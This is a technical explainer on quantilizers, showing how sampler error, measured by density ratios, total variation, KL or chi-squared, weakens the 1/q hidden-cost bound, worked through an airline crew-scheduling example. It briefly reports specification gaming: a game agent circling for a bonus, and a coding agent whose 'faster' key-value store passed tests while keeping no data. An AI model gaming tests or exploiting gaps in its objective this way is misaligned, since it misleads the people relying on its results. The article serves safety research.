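# How non-uniform near-optimal samplers weaken quantilizer cost guarantees

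## What does a quantilizer promise, and why does it need a sampler?

A quantilizer is a rule for choosing a software agent's actions without optimizing as hard as possible. It ranks a trusted collection of actions by score and picks one at random from the top slice, whereas a conventional agent takes the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea in the 2015 paper *Quantilizers*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) still lists it among the alternatives to agents that maximize utility outright.

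An optimizer needs a written objective, and that objective usually leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the post that announced Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with an objective that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. Milder failures have already happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a game-playing program that drove its boat in a small circle to collect a single bonus because this scored better than finishing the race.

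The stated objective, U, is the score the designer wrote down, e.g., money earned or the number of crews a timetable requires. The cost, c, is the harm a solution does that U fails to capture. Nobody knows c. The theory assumes only that it is never negative, so a solution may be worse than its score suggests, but hidden benefits never offset hidden harms. The base distribution, γ, gives each available solution a probability, and the theory measures harm relative to it. In MIRI's example, the base weights actions by how likely a human would be to perform them.

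The post *When to use quantilization* offers an intuition for trusting such a base. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures when writing down the objective, but the forgotten failures should be ones the teacher rarely commits. Drawing from the teacher's own behaviour therefore does little hidden harm on average. Everything below depends on this assumption about the base.

### The rule, including ties

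For a fraction q between 0 and 1, a q-quantilizer sorts the solutions by U, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. At q = 1 it copies the base. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that can only choose solutions with nonzero base probability. The "top 1%" means 1% of the base's probability, which is the same as 1% of the list of solutions only when the base is uniform.

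The cut seldom falls neatly between two solutions, least of all in scheduling, where thousands of solutions can have the same score. For a solution a, let G(a) be the total base probability of all solutions that score strictly better, and T(a) the total base probability of all solutions with exactly the same score, a included. The exact quantilizer distribution Q is then:

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if G(a) + T(a) ≤ q (the whole tied group fits inside the top slice);
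- Q(a) = 0, if G(a) ≥ q (better solutions have already filled the slice);
- Q(a) = [γ(a)/T(a)] × [(q − G(a))/q] otherwise (the cut runs through the group, and its members share what is left in proportion to their base probabilities).

Suppose there are ten equally likely solutions and q = 0.25. One solution scores 9, another scores 8, three score 7 and the rest score less. The quantilizer picks each of the two best with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The three tied solutions split the remaining 0.2 equally, so each has a probability of about 0.067.

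Taylor has handled ties in more than one way. One is the proportional split above, which Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also uses. Another, which Carey's definition follows, allows tied actions to be sorted in any order. One of the three tied solutions would then get the whole 0.2 and the other two would get nothing. Both conventions keep each solution's probability at or below γ(a)/q (0.4 in the example), which is all the guarantee needs. But with an arbitrary order, which tied solutions can be sampled at all depends on how they happen to be sorted, so the proportional split is the better reference point when ties are common.

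### The promise

The expected cost of a draw from Q is at most 1/q times the expected cost of a draw from γ. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%, has at most 10 times the base's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. This bound follows from the cap on Q, which never multiplies a solution's base probability by more than 1/q. It holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer can use it without knowing c. Taylor also proved that, among the strategies that keep expected cost within this limit, quantilization does best on the stated objective.

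Carey restates the promise in terms of what the designer really wants. Suppose true performance is the stated objective U minus a hidden cost, and the base's expected hidden cost is at most k. The quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score on U minus k/q. With k = 1, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the possible deduction from 10 to 100, so the guarantee improves only if the expected score rises by more than 90. Where U is nearly flat, the best choice is q = 1, which means imitating the base.

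The promise is only relative to the base distribution γ, which may itself be flawed. MIRI's post acknowledges that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies γ, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. The guarantee also relies on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Carey extends it to hidden benefits with a known ceiling, though with a weaker bound, and shows that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base keeps any guarantee. A finite expected cost under γ is enough for the inequality to mean something, so a commenter on the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* slightly overstates the requirement in saying that the guarantee fails unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The practical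 worry is fair, though, because if one rare catastrophe accounts for nearly all of the base's expected cost, nobody will learn its size by watching ordinary draws.

### Where hidden cost comes from

Better specifications may not remove the need for quantilizers. Even if a computer can prove that a plan meets every written requirement, the plan could still cause harm that the requirements don't rule out.

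*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two mismatches that a proof cannot check. One is between the written requirements and what people actually want, and the other is between the assumed environment and the real one. In one case, a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version had six times the throughput and failed none of the correctness tests, but it kept no data. The values in the benchmark followed a pattern, so the program could work out each one again whenever a test asked for it. The written requirements did not say that the store had to keep data, and the test data did not resemble real data. Krentsel and colleagues use "model gap" only for the mismatch with the environment. The distinction makes little difference for a quantilizer, because either mismatch lets a solution score well and still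 do harm, so "model gap" can refer to both here.

The same limit applies to the most ambitious verification proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes AI systems with a formal safety guarantee, built from a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so the paper requires that model to cover all future effects that bear on safety, which is a demanding condition.

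Airline crew scheduling is an easier case to picture. Airlines must respect legal limits on flying time, duty time and rest, and an optimizer can build schedules that satisfy all of them. In *The Best Rest*, Hellerström, Eriksson and colleagues (2010) built such schedules from the timetables of China Southern, Lufthansa and Northwest, under the US, European and Chinese rules of the time. They then estimated how alert the pilots would be, using a model developed for Boeing that predicts alertness from sleep history and the body clock.

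None of the three rulebooks fully protected against low alertness. The worst patterns they allowed included daytime rest periods, when pilots would find it hard to sleep, and duty periods of maximum length that ended close to midnight. The rules are based on hours of rest, regardless of whether a person can sleep during them. The US rules, which had no real duty-time limits and allowed rest periods as short as eight hours, gave the most efficient schedules and the least protection against fatigue. Hellerström and colleagues write of an "illusion of safety". Their findings call for some caution because, as they acknowledge, the rules are those of 2010 and the alertness model had not been fully validated in airline operations.

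In the terms above, U is the efficiency of the schedule and c is the harm from exhausted pilots. The optimizer is not required to avoid tiring schedules, and it will tend to find them where they are efficient. Improving the rules helps up to a point. Five changes to the Chinese rulebook raised predicted alertness by 250 to 700 points on a scale of 10,000, and average flying time per duty day also rose by 6%. But Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that gaps in the rules have been closed. A quantilizer is meant to limit the harm from the gaps that remain.

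### The price of an exact draw

The insurance covers draws from Q, so somebody has to be able to draw from Q. The textbook method is rejection sampling, which goes back to John von Neumann in 1951. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets it out, the method applies when the target probability of every item is at most M times its probability under some distribution that is easy to sample. One draws an item from the easy distribution, accepts it with probability target/(M × easy), and otherwise tries again. (In work on language models the same phrase often means something else, namely drawing n answers and keeping the best.)

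For a quantilizer, the easy distribution is γ, the target is Q, and M is 1/q. The designer draws a solution from γ, keeps it if it scores above the cut, and discards it if it scores below. A solution exactly on the cut is kept with probability (q − G)/T, which reproduces the proportional split of ties. In the ten-solution example, that probability is 0.05/0.3, or one in six. The designer needs to be able to draw from γ, but doesn't need to write γ down or know anything about c. The designer also needs to know where the cut lies, and estimating that usually takes a preliminary sample.

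Rejection sampling takes many draws when q is small. It needs M draws on average for one acceptance, as *Q-Probe* (2024) notes for a closely related scheme, and for a quantilizer M is about 1/q. Ten draws for q = 0.1 is easy, and a thousand for q = 0.001 is still manageable for many purposes, although a designer who wants a 99% chance of at least one acceptance at that q has to allow for about 4,600. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is already inefficient, because each halving of q adds one bit of selection but doubles the work, so ten bits take about a thousand draws. The post doubts that the method can compete with training a larger model.

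The trade-off is far worse for combinatorial problems, in which a solution is an arrangement of many parts, such as an assignment of crews to flights, and the number of arrangements multiplies with every part added. Sixty yes-or-no decisions allow 2^60 combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. If only one of them is near-optimal, a computer that draws and checks a million combinations per second will need about 36,500 years, on average, to find it. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the ratio M often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the acceptance rate falls sharply.

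Whether the guarantee is useful depends on why near-optimal solutions are rare. If they make up only 2^-60 of the base itself, then q is 2^-60 and the bound is 2^60 times the base's expected cost, which is too weak to help with almost any base. Sampling is also impractical in this case. In other problems, most of the rarity comes from the constraints. Suppose the base is uniform over feasible schedules, and only one raw assignment in 2^60 is feasible. A designer may then use q = 0.001 and get a meaningful bound of 1,000 times the base's expected cost, but the textbook method, rejection sampling from raw assignments, still fails because it almost never produces a feasible schedule.

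Practical systems therefore use alternatives. One is a dedicated sampler for the solutions of a constraint problem. *Constrained Sampling and Counting* (2015) describes a family of samplers built on SAT solvers, which are programs that search for an assignment satisfying a set of logical constraints and can handle millions of variables. The samplers use random hash functions to divide the solutions into small cells, pick a cell at random, and then pick a solution uniformly within it. Kuldeep Meel's thesis, *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018), calls the combination of scalability and strong uniformity guarantees the "holy grail" of the field. Another option is to run an ordinary solver, perhaps with random restarts, and accept whatever near-optimal solution it returns, although solvers may return some solutions much more often than others. A third is to collect a finite pool of good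 candidates and choose from it.

Each of these draws from an actual distribution P, which need not equal Q. Carey raised the same concern about much smaller problems. The quantilizers in Carey's experiments were neural networks trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations of three simulated control tasks and games. Carey warns that such a network only approximates Q, whereas the guarantee applies to Q itself. The quantilizers achieved better true performance in all three tasks than agents trained to maximize the stated objective, but the results against plain imitation were mixed. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee, and their clearest gain over imitation came in a hopping task with no guarantee. These results are encouraging for quantilization as a heuristic, but they are a weak test of the 1/q bound.

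### A million schedules

Suppose an airline has 1,000,000 feasible crew schedules for the coming month, and the base distribution is uniform, so each has probability 1/1,000,000. The best 1,000 by the stated objective form the near-optimal set, so q = 0.001. Because of a model gap, one schedule in that set satisfies every rule and is cheap to run but places the pilots' rest where they cannot sleep. It causes harm C. The other 999,999 schedules have no hidden cost.

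A draw from the base picks the flawed schedule with probability one in a million, so the base's expected cost is C/1,000,000. The exact quantilizer picks uniformly among the best 1,000 schedules, and its expected cost is C/1,000. This is 1,000 times the base's expected cost, the most the guarantee allows. If C is $10 million, the base's expected cost is $10 and the quantilizer's is $10,000. A maximizer would incur the $10 million if the flawed schedule had the top score, and nothing otherwise.

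If the airline could draw feasible schedules uniformly, it could use rejection sampling, at about 1,000 draws per accepted schedule. With real timetables it generally cannot, so another program has to choose among the 1,000 acceptable schedules. If that program returns the flawed schedule with probability p, the expected cost is pC. For an exact quantilizer, p is 1/1,000 by definition, but for a solver or a heuristic sampler, p depends on how the search works.

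## Why does the harm bound depend on the largest density ratio?

In the crew-scheduling example only one schedule did any harm, so the expected cost depended on a single probability. A designer who doesn't know which schedules are harmful needs a bound that holds whichever they are. That bound depends on the density ratio P(a)/γ(a), which is how many times more likely the working system is than the base to select solution a. If M is the largest density ratio over all solutions, the expected cost under P is at most M times the expected cost under γ, and no smaller factor works for every possible cost function.

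### The proof

The upper bound takes two lines:

E_P[c] = Σ P(a) c(a) = Σ γ(a) × [P(a)/γ(a)] × c(a)

≤ M × Σ γ(a) c(a) = M × E_γ[c]

Here E_P[c] is the average cost of a draw from P, and Σ sums over all solutions. Multiplying and dividing by γ(a) gives the first line, and replacing every ratio with the largest one gives the second. The replacement works only because costs are never negative, since a larger ratio on a negative cost would lower the sum.

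This argument applies whether P describes a quantilizer, a solver, a neural network or a human planner. The 1/q guarantee is the special case in which P is the exact quantilizer, whose ratios never exceed 1/q. To confirm that limit, only the solutions tied at the cut need checking. Their ratio is (1/q) × (q − G)/T, which is below 1/q because the cut falls inside the tied group, making q − G smaller than T.

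The bound disappears if P ever selects a solution that the base never selects, because the ratio is then infinite. For example, if the base consists of schedules that human planners have produced, a solver may well find one that no planner would. As Carey points out, the hidden cost of such a solution can be arbitrarily large without changing the base's expected cost.

### Why no smaller factor works

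Taylor proved the converse by constructing the worst possible cost function. It assigns a cost of 1/γ(a*) to a*, the solution with the largest density ratio, and zero to every other solution. The base's expected cost is then γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1, and the system's is P(a*)/γ(a*) = M. A bound with a factor below M therefore fails for this cost function. Together with the two-line proof, this makes M the exact worst-case factor.

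The adversarial cost matters even if nothing makes the real cost adversarial, because the designer doesn't know c, and a guarantee that covers every c has to cover this one. For any particular c, dividing the first line of the proof by E_γ[c] shows that the actual factor is an average of the density ratios, weighted by each solution's share of the base's expected cost. Suppose that 100 of the airline's million schedules are equally harmful and that a solver returns a schedule from this group 20% of the time. The actual factor is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000, even if the solver returns one particular schedule in the group 5% of the time, which gives that schedule a density ratio of 50,000. The factor would be 50,000 if that schedule were the only harmful one.

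A program that always returns the same schedule has a density ratio of 1/γ(a), or a million in the airline example, even if the schedule looks ordinary. Adding a penalty for unusual solutions to the objective and maximizing the total doesn't help. Carey notes that such mixtures of optimization and imitation still choose a single action, and that their worst case is unbounded as the number of actions approaches a continuum.

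*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to limit an optimized but untested policy. It caps each action's probability at β times its probability under a safe policy, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and uses data from the safe policy to choose β. Rescaling can push the largest ratio, and so the factor in the harm bound, back above β. In a test on synthetic problems modelled on biological sequence design, more than 80% of the uncapped policy's proposals soon violated the constraints. A moderate cap reduced the violations and slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations.

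A quantilizer's designer may not be able to use this method. It needs a record of the harm that the safe policy's actions did, whereas c is unknown by assumption. It also needs a way to compute each policy's probability of choosing a given action. A language model provides those probabilities, but an ordinary solver with random restarts returns only a solution.

### The highest score for a given ratio

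Suppose the designer tolerates a factor of at most 1/q. The probability of each solution a is then capped at γ(a)/q. To get the highest expected score, the designer raises the best solution to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This happens when the chosen solutions have a total base probability of q, so the result is the quantilizer. Any other distribution under the same caps either has some probability on a worse solution that could move to a better one or differs only in how it treats ties.

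In the earlier example of ten equally likely solutions with q = 0.25, the quantilizer's expected score is 8.2, and no distribution with density ratios of at most 4 has a higher expected score. A maximizer would score 9, but its largest density ratio would be 10.

The same theorem appears in the mathematics of financial risk. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, e.g., the worst 5%. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (Ang, Sun and Yao, 2015) proves that it equals the highest expected loss achievable by reweighting the base probabilities, if no weight may exceed 1 divided by that percentage (20 for the worst 5%). If "loss" is replaced with "score", the reweighting that attains this maximum is a quantilizer. The proof even splits ties at the threshold in proportion to base probability.

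Applying the theorem to the hidden cost instead of the score shows when a factor of M overstates the possible harm. For a given c, a system with density ratios of at most M has an expected cost no higher than the average over the costliest 1/M of the base. Suppose 10% of feasible schedules have a hidden cost of $100 each and the rest have none. The base's expected cost is $10, so a factor of 1,000 gives a bound of $10,000, but no system can incur more than $100. The expected cost can reach M times the base's only if all the harm falls within a fraction of the base no larger than 1/M. Rare disasters, which are the usual reason for wanting a quantilizer, fit that description.

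### How sampler error multiplies the factor

For any solution that the exact quantilizer can select, the density ratio splits into two parts:

P(a)/γ(a) = [P(a)/Q(a)] × [Q(a)/γ(a)]

The right-hand part comes from selecting good solutions at all, and is 1/q for every solution fully inside the top slice. The left-hand part is the sampler's error. If the sampler makes one of these solutions r times as likely as it should be, the worst-case factor is at least r/q. Because the error multiplies 1/q, the same relative error raises the ratio more when q is small. Doubling one solution's probability raises its ratio from 2 to 4 when q = 0.5, but from 1,000 to 2,000 when q = 0.001.

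In the airline example, with one flawed schedule among the best 1,000 and harm of $10 million, the arithmetic is as follows.

| How often the program returns the flawed schedule | P/Q | P/γ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (exact quantilizer) | 1 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 time in 500 | 2 | 2,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 time in 20 | 50 | 50,000 | $500,000 |
| Always | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | $10 million |

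A designer who can't tell the flawed schedule from the others has to plan for the bottom row.

A sampler exceeds the factor of 1,000 only if it selects some schedule more than 1,000 times as often as the base does. Sometimes returning a schedule from outside the best 1,000 lowers the score but does not by itself break the bound. For example, if the sampler falls back on a plain base draw one time in ten and otherwise samples exactly, its largest ratio drops to about 900.

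*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) makes a similar split for language model systems that generate several answers, discard those that fail a safety filter and return the highest-scoring remaining answer. It separates the unsafe answers that the filter lets through from the further concentration on those answers that the final selection causes, although it measures concentration differently.

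Ratios also multiply over time. An airline builds a new schedule every month, with a factor of 1,000 each time. If the months' hidden costs add up, the factor for the year is still 1,000. But if the harm comes from a particular combination of months, such as the same pilots repeatedly getting bad rest, the relevant ratio is the one for the whole sequence, which can reach 1,000^12, or 10^36, with independent draws. A sampler that doubles one schedule's probability each month can multiply this by up to another 4,096. This helps explain why ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledged. Drawing the whole year's plan at once from its top 0.1% would keep the factor at 1,000 but make the sampling problem much bigger.

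### A threshold does not fix q

People who use optimization software usually ask for a solution within some tolerance of the optimum, such as 1%, rather than choosing q directly. The tolerance defines a near-optimal set, and q is the base probability of that set. If the base is uniform over a million feasible schedules and 1,000 of them lie within 1% of the optimum, an exact draw from the set has a factor of 1,000. If only ten do, the factor is 100,000. The same tolerance can therefore give a factor of 1,000 for January's timetable and 100,000 for February's, and the solver's output may not show the change.

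Passing the threshold is also no evidence that a solver samples, because a solver that always returns the optimum meets every "within 1%" requirement. MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", which means accepting any action that meets a minimum standard, and observes that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice but is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize.

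To calculate the factor, the designer has to know how much base probability the near-optimal set contains. With a uniform base, this means counting both the near-optimal solutions and the feasible ones. Counting the solutions of a constraint problem is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any, and usually much harder.

A guarantee needs only a lower limit on the number of near-optimal solutions and an upper limit on the number of feasible ones. If a search has found 400 distinct near-optimal schedules and there are at most a million feasible schedules, then q is at least 0.0004, and an exact uniform draw from the near-optimal set has a factor of at most 2,500. Unsuccessful base draws can't provide a guarantee because they limit q from above, not below. If 10,000 of them contain no near-optimal schedule, the designer can be about 95% confident that q is below 0.0003 and the factor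 above 3,300, but the draws don't rule out a factor of 3 million.

### Uniform sampling suits only a uniform base

Samplers for constraint problems usually aim to give every solution the same probability. A quantilizer should sample this way only if the base also gives every solution the same probability. Suppose instead that the base reflects the habits of experienced planners, and that the near-optimal set consists of four schedules with a total base probability of 0.1.

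| Schedule | Base γ | Exact quantilizer Q | Q/γ | Uniform sampler P | P/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.25 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.25 | 8.3 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.25 | 28 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.25 | 250 |

Even though the uniform sampler draws exactly uniformly, its worst-case factor is 250, compared with 10 for the quantilizer. In general, a uniform draw from n near-optimal solutions has a largest ratio of 1/(np), where p is the smallest base probability among them, so a single solution that planners almost never choose is enough to make the bound very loose.

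Worse, the error falls on the solutions that the base is meant to discourage. MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer that could do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If the base assigns this strategy a low probability because it is bizarre, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it, even if it scores highly on the written objective. A uniform draw from the high-scoring strategies ignores this information. Schedule D may be new and harmless, or planners may avoid it for a reason that nobody wrote down.

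The designer could remove the mismatch by declaring the base uniform over feasible schedules. The bound would then hold, but relative to a random feasible schedule, which there may be little reason to trust. The legal but exhausting rosters that Hellerström and colleagues generated suggest that feasibility alone is a weak reason to trust a schedule. A factor of 10 on a base with an expected cost of $1,000 gives the same $10,000 bound as a factor of 1,000 on a base with an expected cost of $10.

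### What the proof assumes about hidden effects

The two-line proof requires that costs are never negative, but real solutions sometimes have hidden benefits. Carey works out what happens as this assumption weakens. Let k be the base's expected hidden cost, now counting benefits as negative costs.

If no hidden benefit exceeds some known amount b, a weaker bound survives. Adding b to every cost makes them all non-negative, so the original proof applies, and subtracting b again at the end gives

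E_P[c] ≤ M × k + (M − 1) × b

Carey states this for the exact quantilizer, where M is 1/q, and shows that no other strategy offers a better guarantee in this setting. The base's average may be low only because benefits offset serious harms, and a selective system can drop those benefits while keeping the harms. The extra term can therefore be large. With M = 1,000 and k = $10, possible hidden benefits of up to $5 raise the limit from $10,000 to $14,995, and benefits of up to $100 raise it to $109,900.

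The reverse case has unlimited hidden benefits but no harm greater than some amount h. A maximizer then guarantees true performance of at least the top score minus h, and imitating the base guarantees at least the base's average score minus k. Carey concludes that quantilizing has no advantage here, because one of these two options always has the best guarantee. (The theorem as stated puts every strategy's guarantee below both figures, which can't be right, since the maximizer and the imitator attain them. The proof arrives at a weighted average of the two, so it supports only the claim that no strategy can beat the larger.)

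If hidden effects can be arbitrarily harmful or beneficial, every strategy except exact imitation of the base distribution γ loses its guarantee. Any other distribution P selects some solution a more often than γ does and some solution b less often. Suppose a has a hidden cost of x/γ(a) and b has a hidden benefit of x/γ(b). The base's expected cost is then zero for every x, but the system's is x times the difference between the two density ratios, P(a)/γ(a) − P(b)/γ(b), which grows without limit as x grows. This happens even with exact sampling, because the exact quantilizer has density ratios of 1/q and zero, giving an expected cost of x/q.

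A designer can restore the non-negative assumption by defining cost as the amount by which a solution turns out worse than some reference, such as doing nothing, and as zero if it turns out better. The bound then holds with its original factor, but k must now include all of the base's hidden harm without subtracting its benefits. If ordinary actions often turn out very well or very badly, k is large even though the base is fine on average, and multiplying it by 1,000 gives a limit too high to be useful.

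## Which sampling errors keep the bound and which destroy it?

A quantilizer's harm bound still holds, with a somewhat larger factor, if the sampler's guarantee limits the ratio of each solution's actual probability to its intended probability. A guarantee that limits only the total or average difference between P and Q is not enough, because the whole difference may fall on one harmful solution.

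In the airline example, one of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules causes harm C, so an exact quantilizer has an expected harm of 0.001C. The figures below compare sampling errors in the worst case, where the error raises that schedule's probability as much as the guarantee permits.

### A cap on each solution's probability

A sampler has multiplicative error ε if every solution's probability lies within a factor of 1 + ε of its target. The half of this that matters is P(a) ≤ (1 + ε) × Q(a). Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q, the density ratio is at most (1 + ε)/q, and so

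E_P[c] ≤ [(1 + ε)/q] × E_γ[c]

If a sampler returns some schedules 50% too often (ε = 0.5), the bound on expected cost rises only from 0.001C to 0.0015C, or from $10,000 to $15,000 if C is $10 million. The proportional increase is the same for a thousand near-optimal schedules as for a billion, and the designer doesn't need to know how large C could be.

Pure differential privacy requires the same kind of cap, because it limits the ratio by which one person's data can change the probability of any output. Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, measure a sampler's error by the largest absolute value of ln(P/Q), which they call the infinity distance. (A multiplicative error of 0.5 is an infinity distance of about 0.41.) They note that weaker measures are good enough for computing an integral but not for pure privacy. Weaker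 measures are also not enough for a quantilizer's cost bound.

### Total variation distance

Most theory about random-walk samplers uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. If it is at most δ, then

E_P[c] ≤ E_Q[c] + δ × c_max

where c_max is the largest possible cost. To see why, consider the solutions that P returns more often than Q does. Their excess probability adds up to at most δ, and each unit of it adds at most c_max to the expected cost.

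In the airline example, δ = 0.1 allows an expected cost of 0.001C + 0.1C = 0.101C, which is 101 times that of the exact quantilizer. Without a ceiling on cost, there is no guarantee. Suppose the base's expected cost stays at $10, but the flawed schedule is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, and does $10 trillion of harm. A sampler with δ = 0.1 may then have an expected cost of about $1 trillion. Total variation is still useful when the possible harm is small. If no schedule can do more than $1,000 of hidden harm, an error of 0.01 adds at most $10. But designers mostly want quantilizers for cases where the possible harm has no low limit.

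A smaller total variation distance does not guarantee a smaller ratio. Mangoubi and Vishnoi give an example in which the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the sampler puts probability δ on a subinterval so narrow that the density there is e^(1/δ). Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the largest ratio from about 22,000 to more than 10^43.

*Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) proves that, on a finite set, the largest ratio is at most 1 + δ/m, where m is the smallest target probability, as long as the sampler never leaves the target set. With 1,000 equally likely schedules and δ = 0.1, this again gives 101. To guarantee a multiplicative error of at most 0.5 with this bound, the designer needs δ ≤ 0.0005 for 1,000 near-optimal schedules and δ ≤ 5 × 10^-10 for a billion. Some random walks could meet this requirement because their error shrinks geometrically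 with each step, but someone has to prove that the error shrinks this way for the problem at hand.

Total variation error also affects the base. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2025) considers a target distribution whose probabilities change by a factor of at most e^ε when one person's data changes. If the sampler is within total variation β of the target, the guarantee gains an additive term of β(e^ε + 1). The sampler errs on both the original and the changed dataset, and the factor e^ε multiplies one of these errors.

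A quantilizer has the same asymmetry. An error of δ in sampling from Q adds δ × c_max. If the designer's base is only within δ′ of the trusted one, even exact sampling from its top slice can add (δ′/q) × c_max, which is 0.1 × c_max when q = 0.001 and δ′ = 0.0001. Carey mentions that the quantilizers in the experiments learned only from a sample of demonstrations, without access to the base distribution itself. If the base is a neural network trained to imitate people, its errors on rare actions may therefore matter much more than sampling errors.

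### Only excess probability matters

The harm bound needs an upper limit on each solution's probability, but not a lower one. Suppose a sampler never returns half of the 1,000 near-optimal schedules and draws uniformly from the other half. Its total variation distance from Q is 0.5, but it returns no schedule more than twice as often as Q does, so the expected cost is at most 0.002C. The sampler above had a distance of only 0.1, yet its expected cost could reach 0.101C.

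Some samplers guarantee only the lower limit. Much of the work on sampling solutions to logical constraints comes from hardware testing, where engineers feed random valid inputs to a simulated chip to find bugs. Any input may expose a bug, so each needs a reasonable chance of selection. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses*, define a near-uniform generator as one that returns each of N solutions with probability at least some constant fraction of 1/N. If the fraction is one half, each of the 1,000 schedules has a probability of at least 0.0005. The other 999 could then have a combined probability of only 0.4995, leaving 0.5005 for the flawed one. The expected cost would be 0.5005C, about 500 times that of the exact quantilizer.

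For UniWit, the sampler in that paper, the proven fraction is one eighth, so the theorem allows an expected cost of about 0.875C. In the tests, the output was much more even than the theorem guarantees, and Chakraborty and colleagues call it fairly uniform in practice. But if a sampler returns one result far too often, a tester only wastes some simulation time, while an airline could end up running the exhausting roster most months.

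The terms "near-uniform" and "almost-uniform" are easy to mix up. *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) distinguishes three definitions. The last column gives the probabilities each definition allows in the airline example, with ε or the constant fraction set to 0.5.

| Definition | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Range for 1,000 schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive almost-uniform | (1 − ε)/N | (1 + ε)/N | 0.0005 to 0.0015 |
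| Multiplicative almost-uniform | 1/[(1 + ε)N] | (1 + ε)/N | 0.00067 to 0.0015 |
| Near-uniform | a constant fraction of 1/N | no separate limit | 0.0005 to 0.5005 |

Both almost-uniform definitions have the same cap, so both keep the harm bound at (1 + ε)/q when the base is uniform. The word "additive" is misleading because the error is still a proportion of 1/N. If ε were added directly to a probability, a sampler with ε = 0.5 could return one schedule half the time. Chakraborty and Meel's tester measures distance from uniform using the ℓ1 distance, which has the same weakness as the total variation distance but is twice as large, so readers need to check which one a paper reports.

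### KL divergence and chi-squared

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from γ is the average of ln(P/γ) over draws from P. Language model developers often limit or penalize it during training to keep a model close to a trusted base. An exact quantilizer has P/γ = 1/q throughout its top slice, apart from ties at the cut, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q), about 6.9 for q = 0.001. A designer might therefore limit KL divergence to 6.9, hoping for the same protection.

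A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee than a cap on the probability ratio. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact KL divergence for a system that copies the base except for a fraction α of the time, when it produces one chosen outcome. If the outcome's base probability is tiny compared with α, the divergence is roughly α × ln(α/base probability). By the exact formula, a KL limit of ln 1,000 lets an event with a base probability of 10^-9 reach a probability of about 0.37, while a ratio cap of 1,000 holds it to 10^-6. For the flawed schedule, which has a base probability of one in a million, the KL limit allows an expected cost of about 0.55C, compared with 0.001C under the ratio cap.

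KL divergence can stay small despite a large sampling error because it averages the logarithms of probability ratios. If a system produces an event 370 million times too often, the log-ratio for that event is only about 20.

The chi-squared divergence penalizes large ratios more heavily, because it averages (P/γ − 1)² over the base. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz),

E_P[c] ≤ E_γ[c] + √(χ² × Var_γ[c])

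where Var_γ[c] is the variance of the hidden cost under the base. The exact quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, or 999. A system with the same divergence can have an expected cost of up to 0.032C from the flawed schedule. That's much better than under the KL limit, but still 32 times the quantilizer's. The bound does at least work without a ceiling on cost, provided the variance is finite, although a designer who doesn't know c is unlikely to know its variance.

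These measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, whose order k determines how heavily large ratios count. *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* treats the logarithm of the largest ratio as the divergence of infinite order. *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026) states that KL divergence is the limit as k approaches 1, that the divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), and that the divergence never falls as k rises. An exact quantilizer has a divergence of ln(1/q) at every order, so it is fair to compare the orders under the same limit. The table shows how likely an event with a base probability of 10^-9 can become if the designer limits each measure to ln 1,000.

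| Measure limited | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Order 1 (KL) | 0.37 |
| Order 2 (chi-squared) | 0.001 |
| Order 10 | 0.000004 |
| Infinite order (largest ratio) | 0.000001 |

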